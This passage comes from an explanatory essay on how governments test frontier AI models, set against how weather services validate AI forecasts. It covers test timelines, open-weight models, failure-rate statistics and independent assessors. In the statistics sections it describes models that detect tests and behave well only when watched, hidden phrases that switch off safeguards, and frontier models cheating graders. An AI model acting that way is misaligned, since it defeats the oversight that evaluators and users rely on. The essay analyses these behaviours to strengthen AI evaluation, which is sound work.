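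AISI starts with light tests and goes further only if the results are worrying. At the slow end, all three levels of testing would take well over a month, more than the 30-day maximum in the American framework. The two weeks AISI spent on one scaffold would use nearly half of that time. Under time pressure, testers are likely to drop the slowest work first, including the uplift studies, which come closest to measuring real harm.

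The sequence also depends on the light tests catching every case that needs a closer look, and AISI calls it an open question whether they do. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody runs the deeper test that would have found it.

Testers can save time by preparing in advance. AISI reuses its tasks and software from one model to the next. It also retests some models after release, and recommends testing again whenever a developer adds tools or makes a major update. CAISI is working on the slower methods too, and its draft guide to uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

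Testing after release helps less with open-weight models. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model a month after release, its developer can restrict or withdraw the model. But once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, anyone could keep a copy, regardless of what a fuller assessment later found.

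## Which parts of the weather services' method work for frontier AI?

How much a government can borrow from the weather services' method depends on what it wants to know about a frontier model. A tax office considering a model to sort its letters wants to know whether the model sorts them well, much as NHC wanted to know whether Google's hurricane model forecast well. AISI and its American counterpart mostly want to know whether somebody could use a model to do serious harm, or whether an AI agent might do harm that nobody asked for. Such events are rare, and in cases of misuse an attacker works hard to cause them.

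| What weather services have | Frontier model as a tool for an agency's own work | Frontier model as a source of rare or deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known within days | Yes, for most office tasks | Almost none |
| An agreed truth | Mostly, since staff can agree on the right answer | Partial: clear for hacking tasks, disputed for weapons advice |
| A public baseline | Partial: how well staff do now, if anyone has measured it | Partial: experts, older models, or people with only the internet |
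| Public training data | None, but the agency's own files can make up for it | None |
| A copy the agency can run | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models only |
| Rules fixed in advance | Yes, if the agency writes them down | Partial: few published thresholds |
| Expert users | Yes, its own staff | Partial: specialists who play the attacker |
| A new test after each change | Partial: the developer decides when a closed model changes | Partial, and only while access lasts |

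### Outcomes, truth and baselines

A clerk can check by the afternoon whether a model put a letter in the right pile. Some forecasts about world events also come true or fail quickly, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI agents on them with a measure descended from the meteorologists' skill score. If an agent gives an 80% chance to something that then happens, its squared error is 0.04. A baseline forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25, so the agent's skill is 1 − 0.04/0.25, or 84%. (Foresight Arena uses the difference between the two errors instead of the ratio.)

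Real outcomes can still mislead. The same paper describes an experiment in which six frontier models traded real money for 57 days. They lost between 16% and 31% on one prediction market and about 1% on average on another. The paper attributes this gap to factors other than forecasting ability. NHC's scoring rules address a similar problem by leaving out hours when a storm was no longer a tropical cyclone.

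Testers can check hacking ability directly because an attack either works or it doesn't. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Nobody can check advice on making a poison so directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about the endpoint of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft. Meteorologists also disagree about what is true, as they did over heat records, but they could use thermometers to settle that dispute.

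NHC gives its statistical baseline only the information that forecasters had at the time. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, a version that uses the corrected best track has much smaller errors, so using it would understate the forecasters' skill. The AI Security Institute faces similar choices when it compares a model with people. It has to decide whether the people may use the internet, how long they get and whether they have a reason to try hard, and each choice can change the result.

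AI testers also lack a baseline that stays the same for decades. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) says the field forecasts progress "without a common ruler". New versions of a benchmark can change its scale, and most substantive measurements come from a single programme. The paper could match data on resources with data on ability for only seven systems.

### Data, rules, users and re-testing

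Weather services could test GraphCast on years outside its training data because they knew which years it had trained on. An agency doesn't know what a closed language model trained on, but the agency's own confidential files are probably new to the model. Even new data may not provide an independent test, though. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that rain gauge readings from years in the training data don't provide one, because they recorded the same weather. Similarly, rewording a public exam question doesn't make it an independent test for a model that trained on the original.

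NHC's rules are older than the models it scores. A tax office can also write down its pass mark before it sees any results. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a long-term goal of defining in advance which test results would put a model above a danger threshold. The American threshold exists but is classified. Weather services also have an international body, WMO, that can bring people together to agree on methods. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes a workshop where more than 200 experts discussed how to evaluate AI forecasts before services use them. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), think AI needs similar institutions and norms, and look to aerospace, transport and drugs for examples.

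An agency's staff can judge a tool for their own work, as German forecasters did with AICON. They should judge what the end user will see. Aitken and colleagues, who write about forecasts for farmers in poorer countries, explain that farmers might take a message promising a 90% chance of rain to mean a lot of rain and spend money on flood protection. In tests for deliberate harm, the users who matter are criminals, so specialists have to imitate them. According to the AI Security Institute, these specialists usually try each scenario only once, which is too few attempts to estimate how often an attack would work.

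Agencies can re-test closed models, but the developer controls when. ECMWF could run GraphCast from the old and new analyses for the same dates because it had the weights. A tax office that relies on a closed model may lose access to the version it tested.

Weather services also have the advantage of a second way to make the same forecast. In his newspaper column *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, Mukunda treats AI weather models as a warning for every organisation that relies on AI. He describes an experiment in which University of Chicago researchers trained FourCastNet on four decades of weather data without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above. Given the conditions that preceded Category 5 storms, the model always predicted a Category 2. Mukunda fears that organisations will get rid of whatever could catch such a mistake, such as physics-based models in weather forecasting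 and experienced managers in companies.

He probably overstates how badly current weather models handle extremes, since the newer ensembles have beaten ECMWF's on record heat. But his point about the second method matters for frontier AI. Nobody has equations that predict what a language model will do, so human experts are the only comparable check. If a tax office dismissed its letter sorters after a good trial, it would lose its way of noticing when the model got worse.

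### What a clean record proves

If a model fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

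| Trials without a failure | Failure rates excluded | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | Above about 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | Above about 0.003% | 30 |

If the tax office tests a model on 1,000 letters drawn at random from last month's post and the model misfiles none, the office can expect no more than about 300 misfiled letters in the next 100,000. That result is useful because people whose letters are misfiled can write again. A failure rate that could be as high as 3,000 in a million requests would be unacceptable in a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

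*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to the benchmarks that AI companies use. AdvBench, a widely cited one, has 520 harmful prompts, so a perfect result excludes only failure rates above 0.57%. A model that failed on one in 10,000 such prompts would get a perfect result 95% of the time.

Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change the view of someone who considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts it only to 44%. Kaur therefore defends benchmarks as evidence about common failures but not about rare catastrophic ones.

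A skilled attack can provide far more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team gets none, the odds that the model is dangerous drop to a ninth of what they were. Matching that with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output, if dangerous models produced it on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But the team has to know its own success rate, which it can only measure by trying its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish the rate. A government could perhaps make such a model itself from an open-weight one.

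### When the trials don't resemble real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Prompts often fail the first assumption because their writers make many variants of one idea. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's formula for the effective number of trials is

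n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ the correlation. This gives about 290, so the bound is roughly 1% instead of 0.3%. Hurricane forecasts have the same weakness, since NHC makes a new one for the same storm every six hours.

It is harder to establish whether the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared the wording of two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real queries from ordinary users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

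A model that reacts to being tested breaks the assumption that it behaves the same in tests as in real use. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Of 1,000 trials, only about 100 measure how it behaves in real use, and there is about a 37% chance that all of those pass without a failure. The tester would then report a failure rate below 0.3%, while users experience 1%. If the model detects every test, more trials of the same sort don't help.

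NHC's scoring does not affect a hurricane's path. Google's weather model also can't perform better in testing than in use, because NHC scores the same forecasts its forecasters use. Testers can evaluate frontier AI in a similar way only where they can examine records of real use, which the developer or the customer normally holds.

Unlike weather, attackers seek out the inputs a model handles worst, and the 3/n rule bounds only the average failure rate over the inputs tested. If a particular phrase switches off a model's safeguards and appears in one request in a million, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who learns the phrase will succeed every time.

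More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops guarantees for AI agents that may try a long task several times, but cautions that the guarantees hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Changing those assumptions can alter the result substantially.

### Open-weight models

Any government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, so these models are the closest equivalent in frontier AI to Pangu-Weather. The tester can host the model privately, inspect its internals and train it further, and the developer can't change or withdraw the copy. The UK AISI uses open weights for some of its research into how models work. Safeguards are also a smaller obstacle to testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI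 found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

But these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

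| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | General ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in hacking to one from February 2026. So the late-2026 estimates of the gap range from about three to seven months, and the larger ones are for hacking, the ability that worries governments most. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the most capable model in existence is probably larger.

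A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models matters a great deal when abilities jump. Tests of the best open-weight model in March 2026 could not have revealed what Mythos Preview would be able to do in April. But such tests do show what criminals can already run without safeguards, and the lag gives a rough idea of how long defenders have before everyone can use the abilities of today's closed models. A government can also practise its testing methods on an open-weight model without the risk that a company will take it away.

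### Outside assessors and published criteria

*Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) quotes a meteorologist as saying "we need an underwriter's lab for AI evaluation", meaning an independent laboratory like those that certify electrical goods. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan Liu to add something similar to the American frontier-model process. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the classified evaluation standards, but government agencies would still make the final decision.

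These centres operate under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. That is an improvement on federal cloud security, the model Liu uses, where cloud companies pay their assessors.

Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but says the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. This answers the concern about cost better than the one about time, because the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it, and the assessor would need some of those days unless it checked the benchmark beforehand. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which wants to use the models. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues for dividing power over AI more widely, between intelligence and civilian agencies and between government and third parties.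 A civilian sponsor for the centres would do more to divide power in this way.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The White House would presumably object, since it has withheld its whole framework on security grounds. But NIST could publish the criteria without disclosing anything about the benchmark, and a company that the government turned down could see why.

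### Unseen tests and published rules

Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain test sets that developers can't see, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8–10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. One would expect this difference if some developers had trained on the public questions.

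The objection to a secret test is that outsiders can't check it. Weather forecasting has a similar problem when a company doesn't want to publish its forecasts immediately. Aitken and colleagues suggest that the company give them to a trusted third party or publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered. When the company later releases the forecasts, anybody can recalculate the code to confirm that they are unchanged. A testing agency could do the same with its questions and release them once they had become too easy. This wouldn't work for questions that are still dangerous to publish, and it doesn't stop a developer from reading questions that the agency sends to a model on the developer's own servers.

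Publishing the rules of a test is different from publishing its questions. Kaur proposes that, before anyone decides whether to release a model, testers register the harms they are looking for, the failure rate they want to detect and the criteria for the decision. Experience with weather models suggests that developers will aim for whatever the rules reward, since models trained to minimise a standard error measure produced blurred maps. Meteorologists responded by adding measures that penalise blur, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues now treat a good standard score as necessary but not sufficient for an AI weather model. AI testers would have to revise their rules in the same way, and publish each revision before using it.

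Weather scientists may soon need help from AI testers in return. AI agents now do some of the work of building forecast models, and frontier models sometimes cheat to satisfy a grader. Aitken and colleagues therefore want humans to be able to certify that no agent used the test data while building a model, but they leave open how to do this.

### Live trials inside agencies

NSF NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre, considers tests on withheld data insufficient and wants evidence that a model works in real conditions. The same standard would suit agencies that adopt frontier AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes permanent testing inside the Defense Department, which the federation says lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks.

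A live trial can expose the public to an untested system, but an agency can avoid most of this risk by running the model beside its staff, who decide each case before they see the model's answer. This would also separate what the model contributes from what the staff would have done anyway. NHC could not do this during Hurricane Melissa, but a tax office faces no such emergency. However, these trials are slow, and a closed model may change before they end. They measure usefulness and ordinary error, so they would provide very little evidence about weapons or deliberate attacks.

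### Does a tester need a laboratory's resources?

Scale AI describes an arrangement in which the company builds and runs the tests, while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results. On this view, an agency doesn't have to match a laboratory. But Scale sells testing, so it has an interest in the arrangement. A government that only interprets results has also given up control over who runs the model.

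Aitken and colleagues make a better case for small testers. They argue that the developer of a proprietary weather model should have to show that it beats the leading open models at the task in question, with evidence clear enough for an evaluator without deep training in the methods to confirm. NHC needed far fewer resources to find that Google's hurricane model was accurate than Google needed to build it, because checking a specific claim against good data takes much less work than building the system.

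The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) takes the opposite view of a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having the capacity to finish on time. The institute also suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster than a private testing industry built from scratch.

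The statistics support the institute's position when the harm is rare. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with a closed model from early 2026. At that price, 1,000 runs without a failure would cost $85,000 and rule out failure rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 0.003% for one model on one type of test would take 100,000 such runs and cost $8.5 million, more than half of the American centre's 2026 budget.

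Shifting the burden of proof to the maker would save a small agency buying a tool much of this expense, since the agency can turn down a product that comes without the evidence. The American centre can't turn a model down, because the current voluntary rules let a developer release it to the public whether or not the evidence has convinced anyone.
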